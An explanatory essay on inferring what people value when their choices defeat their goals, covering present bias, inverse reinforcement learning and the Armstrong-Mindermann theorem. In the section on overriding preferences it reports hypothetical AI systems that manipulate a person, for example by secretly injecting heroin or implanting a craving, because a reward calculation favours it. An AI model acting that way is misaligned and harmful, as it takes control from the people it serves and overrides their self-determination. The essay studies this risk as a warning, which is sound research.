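# Mistake or Manipulation? Inferring What People Value When Their Choices Work Against Their Goals

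## What can explain a choice that defeats the chooser's own goals?

People often act against goals they sincerely hold. They plan to save and then spend, or mean to sleep and keep scrolling. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied such choices, because anyone who wants to help a person must first decide how far her behaviour is evidence of what she wants. A self-defeating choice may come from the person's own limits, such as a bias or a false belief, or from someone else steering her or changing what she wants. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem, since many of their systems learn what people value from their behaviour.

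Suppose Ana says she wants to save money, but on seven evenings out of ten she buys something from a shopping app, usually after it sends her a notification. At least four explanations fit her behavior.

### Four readings of the same purchases

Ana may value the purchases more than she says. Perhaps she enjoys the parcels, can afford them, and talks about saving because it sounds responsible. If this hidden value explains her choices, nothing went wrong on those seven evenings, and only her description of her goals is inaccurate. If a friend, a bank or a software assistant blocked the app to help her, they would deprive her of something she wants because of a remark about saving. A helper should leave her alone, or find her the same goods at a lower price.

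She may instead have a present bias, which means she gives extra weight to whatever happens right now. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) works through an example of an investment that also fits Ana's case. Suppose passing up a purchase loses her 4 units of satisfaction this evening, and the saved money brings her 6 units later. Ana counts everything that is not immediate at half its value. In the morning both the loss and the gain lie ahead, so she halves both, and saving comes out at −2 + 3 = +1. She sincerely resolves to save. By evening the loss is immediate and counts in full, while the gain still counts for half, so saving comes out at −4 + 3 = −1, and she buys. The app is not essential to this explanation, since a bakery on her way home could have the same effect. A helper who accepts this explanation might offer her an automatic transfer to a savings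 account on payday, so that she decides in advance. That help assumes that her morning preference reflects her real interests and her evening preference does not, which the arithmetic cannot establish. As Beshears and colleagues also point out, a person like this has two competing sets of preferences, and choosing between them takes a further assumption about what is good for her.

Exploitation is a third possibility. The company behind the app may have learned when its customers are weak and timed its messages for those moments. In that case Ana's savings goal is real, and her purchases are better evidence about the app's design than about her. The helper should deal with the app, for example by muting its notifications, and a regulator may have a role as well. Practices roughly like this are common enough that regulators act on them. The European Commission's *Temu commits to complying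 with EU consumer protection rules* (2026) reports that the online marketplace Temu agreed in November 2026 to drop fake discounts, pressure messages such as "almost sold out", and games that shoppers had to play before they could enter the shop. *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced proceedings that the Commission opened that February against another shopping platform over points and rewards for engagement. Neither case establishes that any particular customer bought against her own goals. A regulator can forbid a practice without knowing that, but Ana's helper needs to know whether Ana did.

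Finally, the app may have changed what Ana wants. After a year of notifications, she may have acquired a liking for new things, and her talk of saving may reflect what she used to want. If so, buying satisfies her. This preference change is awkward for the helper, because serving her present wants endorses whatever the company did to her, while restoring her old ones overrides what she wants now. Muting the notifications may do little, because the liking no longer depends on them.

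### What Ana says and what she does

Ana's purchases show what economists call her revealed preferences. This idea comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, and it holds that a person prefers whatever she chooses over the available alternatives. Ana's remark about saving gives her stated preference, which one learns by asking. The two conflict here, and neither automatically overrides the other. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people do not always report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can change the answer.

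Choices are imperfect evidence of what people value. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They readily accept that the two coincide when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but are much more doubtful when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Surveys find that workers on average think such shares are less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may reflect confusion about risk rather than a taste for it.

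They list five warning signs that people's choices do not serve their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. At least two apply to Ana. Marketing is easy to underrate because people tend to assume that advertising mainly informs. Funds that track the same index of American shares charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten, and differences in service do not explain the range. They attribute part of the range to effective marketing.

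The evidence on passive choice is even more striking. Four companies changed the default in their retirement plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them unless they objected. The new default is unlikely to have more than doubled employees' wish to save for old age. Similarly, the payday transfer that a helper might offer Ana would probably work, but partly through her passivity, so the resulting savings would be no clearer evidence of her values than the parcels are.

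A factual mistake can also produce the same behaviour. Beshears and colleagues note that a household that saves little may care little about the future, or may care a great deal but underestimate its future medical bills. Similarly, Ana may not know how much seven small purchases add up to by the end of the month.

### Limits that lie inside the person

Bounded rationality, the idea that people act with limited time, knowledge and attention, covers biases, ignorance and inattention. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable and well-ordered preferences, and can calculate which option ranks highest. He found no evidence that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity, and proposed treating some of the constraints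 on a decision as limits of the person making it.

People make decisions manageable by simplifying them. Someone selling a house may set a price she considers acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out whether a better one would follow. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions. There are something like 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, but by looking only for clearly good outcomes, he could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than a hundred. Shortcuts like these are usually sensible because considering every option would take too long.

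However, they do produce errors that follow a pattern. Ana might have a rule of buying anything useful at half price. In an honest shop, the rule saves her effort and costs her little money. In a shop that invents its discounts, the same rule fails repeatedly in ways that benefit the seller.

### How a machine would read Ana

A computer system that learns from Ana has to solve the helper's problem mathematically. The standard approach is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives the system a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and the system learns by trial and error how to collect a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell posed this problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*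 (2000).

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that also covers the parallel work in economics, describes a practical use of the method. A team used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Simply copying what people do would not help Ana, because a perfect copy of her would go on buying from the app. A system can help her do better than she does now only if it has some idea of her goals that is separate from her behaviour.

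Two more terms, policy and planner, make the separation precise. A person's policy is what she would do in every situation, including when somebody is influencing her. Ana's policy covers evenings with and without a notification, including evenings that never occur. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add the planner, the process that turns her reward function into her policy. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. Applying planner *p* to reward function *R* gives policy *π*, written *p*(*R*) = *π*. In these terms, the four explanations of Ana's evenings are as follows.

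| Explanation | Ana's reward function | Ana's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden value | Ranks buying above saving | Sound |
| Present bias | Ranks saving above buying | Overweights the present, with or without the app |
| Exploitation | Ranks saving above buying | Has a weakness that the notifications trigger |
| Preference change | Used to rank saving higher, now ranks buying higher | Sound |

The hidden-value and preference-change explanations give Ana the same reward function tonight and differ only in what they imply about her past. Present bias and exploitation also attribute the same goals to her as each other, but they predict different behavior when her phone stays silent.

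Most systems do not consider all these rows. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes the usual assumption as optimal behaviour plus some decision noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out and criticises the most common version, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of the product of its expected value and a parameter for how reliably the person chooses. If that parameter is 1, Ana's seven-to-three odds in favour of buying imply that buying is worth ln(7/3), or about 0.85 units, more to her than not buying. The system would conclude that she likes to shop and would treat the three evenings on which she saved as mistakes.

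Random errors do little harm to this kind of inference because they average out with enough data, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that human errors tend to be systematic, and systematic errors do not average out. The underlying objection, as Armstrong and Mindermann put it, is that a person who fails to reach a goal within her reach did not necessarily want to fail. They also proved that even complete knowledge of Ana's policy would not determine her reward function, so giving the system more freedom to suppose that she errs creates a different problem.

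### Why bias and manipulation overlap

Ana can be both irrational and manipulated, as a small change to the earlier arithmetic suggests. Suppose that passing up a purchase on a quiet evening is an immediate loss of 2.5 units for Ana, and that a notification about an expiring offer raises the loss to 4. She still counts the later benefit of 6 as only 3. Saving is then worth −2.5 + 3 = +0.5 on the quiet evening, so she saves, and −4 + 3 = −1 after the notification, so she buys. Somebody without the bias would count the full 6 and save on both evenings. Removing either the bias or the notification would prevent the purchase.

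Manipulation usually exploits an existing weakness, although what makes an influence manipulative is disputed. A false "almost sold out" message, however, could mislead even a perfect reasoner who doesn't know how much stock is left. Limited knowledge is part of bounded rationality in Simon's sense, so manipulation and bounded rationality still overlap here, but it would be unfair to call her irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention more extreme cases, such as drug injections and coercive brain surgery, which hardly require a prior flaw in reasoning.

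Preference change can also overlap with the other explanations. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour shapes preferences as well as the reverse, so people often come to like what they are used to doing. Ana might buy in March because a notification arrived at a weak moment, and in September because she has come to enjoy buying. Different explanations may also apply on different evenings of the same week.

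The distinction still matters despite the overlap. If the company designed its messages around Ana's bias, then someone besides Ana is responsible, and the company will probably adapt when she tries to resist, which a bias alone would not do. But the distinction is hard to formalize. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her policy does badly by that function. They concede that their definition has "no natural zero or default". Under this definition, an assistant that left Ana's bias unchanged would count as overriding her, and so would an app that made money from it.

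### Systems that learn from people and influence them

If an economist studying old purchase records misreads Ana, the result is an error in a paper. A recommender system, the software that picks which products or posts to show a user, acts on what it infers about her the same evening. Such systems rely mostly on what users do, so they miss evidence like Ana's wish to save. Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have widely abandoned user ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well.

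The system sends Ana a notification and she buys. It records the purchase as a sign that she likes such things, and sends more notifications. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this error in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they buy, and infers that they really like the product. Chatbots are also open to a version of this error because developers train them on people's judgements of which answer is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count that method among those that treat human choices as roughly rational.

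How much harm the loop does depends on which explanation is true. If Ana secretly values the purchases, the loop serves her well. If she has a present bias, the loop gives that bias more chances to affect her choices. If the notifications themselves cause the purchases, the system's estimate of her taste reflects its own influence. Preference change is the most troubling case, because the estimate may start out wrong and become correct as each purchase shifts Ana's preferences toward it.

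## Can choices alone show which explanation is right?

A recommender that misreads Ana could collect more data to try to correct the error. Armstrong and Mindermann examine the most favourable case, in which an observer knows Ana's entire policy and exactly how the world responds to each of her actions. Watching her for longer would add nothing, because the observer can already predict everything she does. The open question is whether the observer can work out what she wants.

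In a simplified version of Ana's case, she saves on quiet evenings and buys on evenings with a notification. Saving is actually worth 1 to her and buying 0, but the observer sees only what she does.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about goals even when a person makes no mistakes. If every number in Ana's reward function doubled, she would act the same way, but this is harmless because the order of her preferences stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less trivial case, in which the observer knows the person's planner. Adding a bonus for arriving in some situation and subtracting it when she leaves changes the reward function but not her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an observer could resolve such doubts by watching a rational person in enough different environments.

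The economists' version of the method also starts by assuming that people choose rationally. Rawat and Rust explain that when someone's choices look random, researchers assume the person sees something relevant that is missing from the data. Even Ana's original record of seven purchases in ten evenings could then be ten perfect decisions.

An observer who does not know how rational Ana is has to find a planner *p* and a reward function *R* that together produce her policy, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair compatible with the policy. Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner forms a compatible pair with that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also states that for any planner capable of producing Ana's policy, some reward function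 makes it do so. An observer can therefore start from almost any theory of Ana's rationality and find goals that would explain her choices.

Suppose, for example, that Ana's reward function only ranks saving and buying on each of the two kinds of evening. There are four possible reward functions and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible planners and 1,024 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Only 256 of these pairs are consistent with Ana's actual policy, and each reward function appears in exactly 64 of them. An observer who began by treating all pairs as equally likely has learned which planners go with which reward functions, but still has no reason to think any one reward function is more likely than another.

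The probability of seeing policy *π* given reward function *R* is a sum over planners *p*: P(*π*|*R*) = Σ P(*π*|*R*, *p*) P(*p*). Calculating this sum requires P(*p*), a prior belief about how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

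Scientists often have several explanations that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that simplicity does not favour the sensible account of Ana over the silly ones. They begin with three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but describe nobody.

| Degenerate pair | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
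|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing at all | Carries out her policy regardless of reward |
| Greedy planner, policy as reward | To do exactly what she does | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, policy as penalty | To avoid doing what she does | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

They compare explanations by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs need only the policy plus a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

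A similar trick reverses Ana's goals. For any planner *p*, define a planner −*p* that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. If *p*(*R*) produces her policy, so does −*p* applied to −*R*, because the two minus signs cancel. Under this explanation, Ana wants to squander her money but consistently fails to do so. The reversed pair takes only a few more symbols to describe, so simplicity cannot meaningfully separate a person who pursues her goals fairly well from one who pursues the opposite goals very badly.

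For these results, Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can briefly express operations such as negation and picking the largest number. They need this assumption because program length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Ana takes a single character. The assumption seems fair, since ordinary languages meet it.

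The remaining step is to argue that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones because it contains more information. Ana's policy specifies that she buys after a notification. A sensible account adds that this is a mistake and that it leaves her worse off by 1. It must include such a judgement for every situation, and the judgements are intricate. In experiments on anchoring, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include the size of each such effect. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, since they imply either that the person never errs or that she errs by the same amount at every step.

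The additional information also depends on who is judging. American and Indian participants in one study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If choices alone showed which actions were mistakes, such disagreements would be easier to resolve.

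This is the least secure part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. The sensible account may be complicated, but so is human behaviour. If brains contain something like goals and a flawed process for pursuing them, the shortest program for Ana's behaviour might include both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because each contains the policy and something more. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people have looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour for thousands of years without finding one, which they call indicative rather than a proof. The reversed pair is a problem either way, because even if the sensible account were the simplest, the reversed pair would be only a few symbols longer, and a change of programming language could erase that difference.

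Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. The degenerate pairs still count as simple when a program's running time is measured as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone, or of the planner alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But an observer could then treat Ana as wanting nothing on quiet evenings and as wanting to do exactly what she does on other evenings, which would allow the complexity to be divided between the two halves in any proportion.

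### How costly a wrong guess could be

Perhaps an AI that is unsure of Ana's goals could find a cautious course that serves her tolerably well whatever they are. Armstrong and Mindermann use formal regret to show how little room there is for this. The formal regret of a policy is the gap between the best value anyone could achieve by a given reward function and the value that the policy achieves:

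Reg(*π*, *R*) = V\*(*R*) − V(*π*, *R*)

They use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines whose reward signal is corrupt. For any policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions. The AI cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

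We can see why by comparing a reward function with its negative. Whatever a policy gains under one, it loses under the other. Its two regrets therefore add up to the difference in reward between the best policy and the worst, so at least one of them must be half that difference or more. Suppose a helper can silence the app, so that Ana saves, or leave it on, so that she buys, and that buying is worth 0. If saving is worth 1, leaving the app on has a regret of 1. If saving is worth −1, silencing it has a regret of 1. Tossing a coin has an average regret of ½ in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

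A helper who finds the reversed Ana absurd will sensibly ignore this worst case, but the judgement of absurdity does not come from Ana's behaviour.

### Manipulation in the same notation

A person's policy covers situations in which somebody is influencing her, so the same notation can describe manipulation. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add to every situation a variable that an AI sets to 0 or 1 at the start and that never changes. It affects only what the person does. She follows her ordinary policy if the variable is 0, but if it is 1, she follows a policy that perfectly maximises some other reward function, which the AI has picked for her. They call this overriding her reward function.

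For Ana, the variable records whether the app has sent a notification, and the imposed reward function gives 1 to buying and 0 to saving. The observer considers two planners, one of which is rational every evening. The other is rational on quiet evenings, but after a notification it produces a purchase no matter what she wants. The observer also considers two candidate reward functions. Ana's original function gives 1 to saving every evening, while a "twisted" function gives 1 to saving on quiet evenings and 1 to buying after a notification.

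| Planner after a notification | Reward function | What happened to Ana | Fits her policy? | Regret from the notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Twisted | The notification gave her a new want, and she satisfied it | Yes | 0 |
| Forced | Twisted | The notification controlled her and happened to make her do what she wanted | Yes | 0 |
| Forced | Original | She wanted to save, and the notification made her buy | Yes | 1 |
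| Rational | Original | She wanted to save, so she saved | No | – |

A rational Ana with her original goals would save on both kinds of evening, so her behaviour rules out that account. The other three accounts predict her behaviour equally well. One is close to the exploitation story and another to the story of preference change, so the notation can express the difference between the two stories, but we can't use it to tell which is true.

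Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly Ana's policy does by its formal regret, so whether the notification counts as an override depends on which pair's reward function is really hers. The regret is 1 if her original goals are her real ones, which makes the notification an override, and 0 if the twisted function describes her, in which case nothing improper took place. To use this definition to find out whether the app manipulated Ana, we must therefore already know what she wanted after the notification arrived.

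The choice of pair can decide what an AI does. *Rationality and overriding human preferences*, an earlier post on the idea, describes an AI that can secretly inject a man with heroin. Without the injection he chooses a feast, and with it he chooses more heroin. Suppose that the feast is worth ½ and heroin 0 in enjoyment he would endorse as real, but heroin is worth 1 in raw pleasure. An AI that attributes the twisted reward function to him counts enjoyment before the injection and pleasure after it, so it values heroin at 1 and the feast at ½, and injects him. An AI that thinks he always cares about enjoyment values heroin at 0 and leaves him alone. Both AIs have predicted his choices perfectly. *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* adds that he could even be described as someone who loves opiates and is irrational whenever he hasn't been injected.

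### No natural zero

Even with the right reward function, the definition treats an uncorrected mistake as an override, because formal regret compares Ana's result with the best result any of the AI's options would have produced. Suppose she forgets her savings goal and buys something, and the assistant could have reminded her but stayed silent. Her regret is 1, the same as in the notification case.

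*Rationality and overriding human preferences* accepts this result because an AI that knew what people wanted and just watched them struggle would be failing at its job. That is a reasonable standard for an assistant but a poor definition of manipulation, because it treats a silent bystander the same as someone who lies. *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* concedes that there is no clear way to separate telling an AI not to force people to act against their goals from telling it to make them achieve their goals as fully as possible.

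The definition also misses some manipulation. Suppose Ana saves every evening because her bank frightens her with false warnings about her account. She gets the maximum reward under her own reward function, so her regret is 0 and, by the definition, the bank has overridden nothing. Most people would still say the bank had manipulated her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge in a footnote that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". A criterion based on how a preference arose would have to capture something similar.

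Both of the earlier posts also suggest testing whether the planner's output changes with the reward function, which at least aims at the right distinction. Someone who is merely incompetent would act differently if her goals were different, although she would never pursue them well, while someone under an override would do the same thing whatever her goals were.

The test works for heroin but less well for marketing. In the earlier arithmetic, Ana halved future benefits, and a notification raised her immediate loss from 2.5 to 4. On a quiet evening she saves if the later benefit is worth more than 5, and after a notification she saves only if it is worth more than 8. Her behaviour still responds to her goals, so the test would classify it as incompetence, although the company designed the message to exploit her. The test also requires knowing what Ana would do if she had different goals.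 Her policy doesn't show this, because it covers every situation she could be in but only with the goals she actually has.

### Why an AI could gain by overriding someone

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an AI which sincerely tries to maximise a person's reward function may have a reason to override it. Suppose the AI is almost certain that Ana's original reward function is right and gives the twisted one a small probability *ε*. If it leaves her alone and she is fully rational, she achieves the best value by her original function, V\*(*R*). If it overrides her with a new reward function *Rᵃ*, which leads her to follow policy *πᵃ*, the expected value is

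*ε* V\*(*Rᵃ*) + (1 − *ε*) V(*πᵃ*, *R*)

The AI chooses *Rᵃ*, so it can look for a desire that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with Ana's real goals. Suppose it gives her a craving to praise her assistant after saving, worth 2 an evening under the imposed function. She goes on saving, so her original goals lose nothing. With *ε* at 1%, overriding her is worth 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.01 an evening, compared with 1 for leaving her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an enormous reward justifies believing in God.

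If Ana is not fully rational, the AI has a reason to override her even without a strange new goal. Suppose she saves on only seven quiet evenings in ten. By her own reward function, leaving her alone is worth 0.7 an evening, while overriding her so that she pursues that function flawlessly is worth 1. Earlier researchers had argued that a robot serving a person's interests should sometimes disobey her when she is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, since such a robot would also take control away from her.

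The conclusion assumes that being overridden is not in itself a loss, since the original reward function ignores the yes/no variable when it is extended to overridden situations. Suppose instead that Ana loses 0.4 an evening when somebody else decides for her. Then overriding her is worth 0.6, and the AI does better to let her make her mistakes. The notation can represent this loss, but an observer could not infer the 0.4 from her behaviour, so somebody would have to specify it. The incentive to override is therefore best understood as a warning about AIs acting on a reward function that omits this loss.

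### A realistic case

The examples so far have involved unusual characters, such as the Ana who longs to be poor. *Poker example* describes a more ordinary case. Xavier O'Rourke devised it, and Armstrong and Mindermann adapt it in a second appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds two kings, which give her a full house of kings and tens with the shared cards on the table. She loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has played this hand with great confidence. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold, which means giving up the money already at stake.

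She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope that winning big will put him in a good mood. In this hand, one goal is the exact negative of the other.

| | Alice thinks her hand is better | Alice thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

When Alice calls Bob's bet in poker, either she trusts the odds and wants the money, or she takes Bob's confidence to mean he has the better hand, and she wants to lose. Her call rules out some combinations of belief and goal, but it doesn't show which belief or which goal she has. Asking her may not help, because people have strong motives to mislead others about both their poker strategy and their romantic feelings.

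One hand of poker is too little evidence to judge a person by, and *Figuring out what Alice wants* agrees that knowing Alice longer would usually settle the doubt. One could see how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. *Poker example* counters that considering more of her behavior also allows more explanations. An Alice who loves money might accept Bob as a consolation prize, and an Alice who loves Bob might have played hard all evening so that his final victory would feel earned. The theorem guarantees only that some such explanation always exists. These explanations become more contrived as the evidence accumulates, and at some point a sensible person stops believing them.

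### The assumptions people share

Sensible people usually agree on which explanation is right. Most observers would say that Ana has a weakness for shopping, and hardly any would say that she is trying to ruin herself and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to normative assumptions, or beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share many of these assumptions, but do not learn them by observing behaviour. *Figuring out what Alice wants* concludes that inferring people's values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", provided that someone can extract these assumptions and give them to the machine.

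A good objection in the discussion below that post is that the assumptions are themselves hidden in people's heads, so finding them looks like the original problem again. According to the reply, extracting them is indeed no easier than extracting preferences, but it is worth doing because one set of assumptions would serve for everybody, whereas learning Ana's values reveals nothing about Bob's. That would reduce the number of extractions needed without making the first one any easier.

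How much a machine needs beyond people's choices is an empirical question. Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples, such as "the anchoring bias, as illustrated in this scenario, is a bias", and the machine generalises from them. It can then learn about preferences and biases from psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias, which without the labels would be just more human behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled in the brain for a few labels to separate them. Anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and moral feelings about purity reuse part of the machinery of disgust. The machine's categories would then match people's on the labelled examples but diverge on other cases. Greater intelligence would not help, because the question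 itself would be badly posed.

Recent work suggests that weak assumptions about a person's rationality reveal little about what she values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. It assumes only that her average shortfall from the best she could have done shrinks towards zero. Although this assumes far more about her rationality than the theorem does, the observer can in general recover only her preferred action in each situation, not how she ranks the rest. With a much stronger assumption about how her errors are distributed, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, but the paper notes that this assumption fits poorly with bounded rationality. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and uses outside information, namely behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know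 the reward or can label it. For Ana, somebody would have to say on which evenings she got what she wanted.

### Whether the brain could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem about policies, but two people with the same policy might reach their decisions by different routes, and those routes might reveal their goals. They use the poker hand mainly to illustrate this, with two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if the chance is below one half. Both programs call, but someone who could read them would conclude that Alice wants money if she runs the first program and wants Bob if she runs the second, because the second calls when she is likely to lose.

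This reading is correct only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If the program that looks at Bob's manner actually computes the chance that Bob has the better hand, then Alice is treating his confidence as a bluff, and she calls when that number is low, as a player who wants money would. Changing one label reverses her apparent goal, much as the pair of minus signs did. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the symbol-grounding problem, the problem of explaining what makes a symbol inside a system stand for one thing in the world and not another.

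*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* proposes working out what a variable represents from how it behaves over time. If the variable goes up after Bob turns out to have had good cards, and down after he turns out to have been bluffing, it is probably an estimate of his hand. The post also gives a harder case, where Alice's picture of how Bob associates words gets worse with every round of a word game. If that picture belongs to a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she deals with him, it makes more sense to say that she is trying to understand him and failing than that she is trying to lose. Brain scans could provide a little of this evidence for people, since they partly show how a brain handles particular concepts.

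So a physical account of the brain could decide between some explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. It would rely on another normative assumption, that the brain states that look like wants are the ones that count as the person's preferences. That assumption is far more plausible than the idea that Ana is trying to become poor, but nobody could derive it from a brain scan.

A commenter called Veedrac pressed the physical objection further, arguing that even if simplicity fails to separate a pair of mathematical functions from its mirror image, it may still separate a physical person who competently pursues good things from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong replied that a preference is a stance others take towards a person, not a fact about her. He borrowed the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held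 that people treat something as a rational agent because doing so helps them predict it. Armstrong's stance is instead meant to find out what to give the person, and a description that predicts her well can be useless for that purpose.

Veedrac was not persuaded and, in the discussion below the same post, compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can rise or fall with heat, and the mathematics works either way, but some things are still hotter than others. Similarly, even if Ana's reward function can be written with either sign, there could still be a fact about whether she prefers a happy life to agony.

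Veedrac seems right that the theorem alone does not establish that preferences are a stance. It establishes that behaviour underdetermines them, which is also true of many real things. But the comparison with agony and happiness is least useful for the cases Ana's helper faces, because hardly anyone doubts which of those two a person prefers. A brain state that builds up after a notification and fades once Ana has bought something could be a desire and its satisfaction, or a pressure and her relief from it.

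## How can goals be inferred from mistaken choices?

Ana's choices alone cannot show how rational she is, so inferring her goals requires assumptions about her mistakes. Most methods treat her goals as fixed and any choice that fails to serve them as a mistake, but they differ in the kinds of mistakes they assume she makes.

### Random mistakes

The simplest assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people slip at random, and less often when more is at stake. In symbols, the probability that a person makes choice *c* is

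P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* · E[*U*(*c*)])

Here E[*U*(*c*)] is the value she can expect from the choice, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she comes closer to choosing perfectly.

With two options, the logarithm of the odds equals *β* times the difference in value, which is why the value difference inferred from Ana's record was about 0.85 units in favor of buying at *β* = 1. The difference is 8.5 if *β* is 0.1 and 0.085 if *β* is 10, but buying has the higher value for any positive *β*. Given a long enough record, an observer who relies on this formula will therefore conclude that Ana prefers buying, even if they are unsure how much.

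Researchers have often left *β* at 1 without checking it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) simulated people giving feedback to a robot in small grid worlds. They estimated each person's *β* from a practice round with a known goal. When the feedback was very noisy, a robot that used this estimate inferred the person's real goal much better than one that assumed *β* = 1.

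They also found that overestimating *β* does more damage than underestimating it. For example, Ana's seven purchases and three evenings of saving favour the hypothesis that buying is worth 1 more than saving over the reverse hypothesis by a factor of *e*^(4*β*). That is about 1.5 to 1 if *β* is 0.1, 55 to 1 if *β* is 1, and 485 million to 1 if *β* is 5. An observer who overestimates Ana's reliability therefore becomes practically certain after seeing only four more purchases than evenings of saving.

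More surprisingly, fitting *β* also helped when the errors were systematic, for example when the simulated person was short-sighted. This makes noisy rationality more useful than its critics might expect, but it would not work for Ana. Suppose the researchers ask her to save in the practice round, and she still buys on seven evenings out of ten. If *β* cannot be negative, the best-fitting value is 0, and the observer learns only to ignore her choices. If *β* can be negative, the best fit is about −0.85, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. An observer using that value would correctly conclude that Ana wants to save, but would also wrongly conclude that she dislikes every flavour of ice cream she orders.

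### Mistakes with a pattern

A better approach is to say which mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person values. Their own model describes a person by five things: her beliefs about the world, the value she places on each outcome, how steeply she discounts the future, whether she foresees her own lapses, and how noisy her choices are. Calling the whole description *θ* and her observed actions *a*, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

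P(*θ*|*a*) ∝ P(*a*|*θ*) P(*θ*)

The observer infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together. The more one of them accounts for a choice, the less the others are needed to explain it.

In this model people discount hyperbolically, which means that an outcome *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on the thirtieth day and prefers the $100. A "naive" person does not anticipate this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

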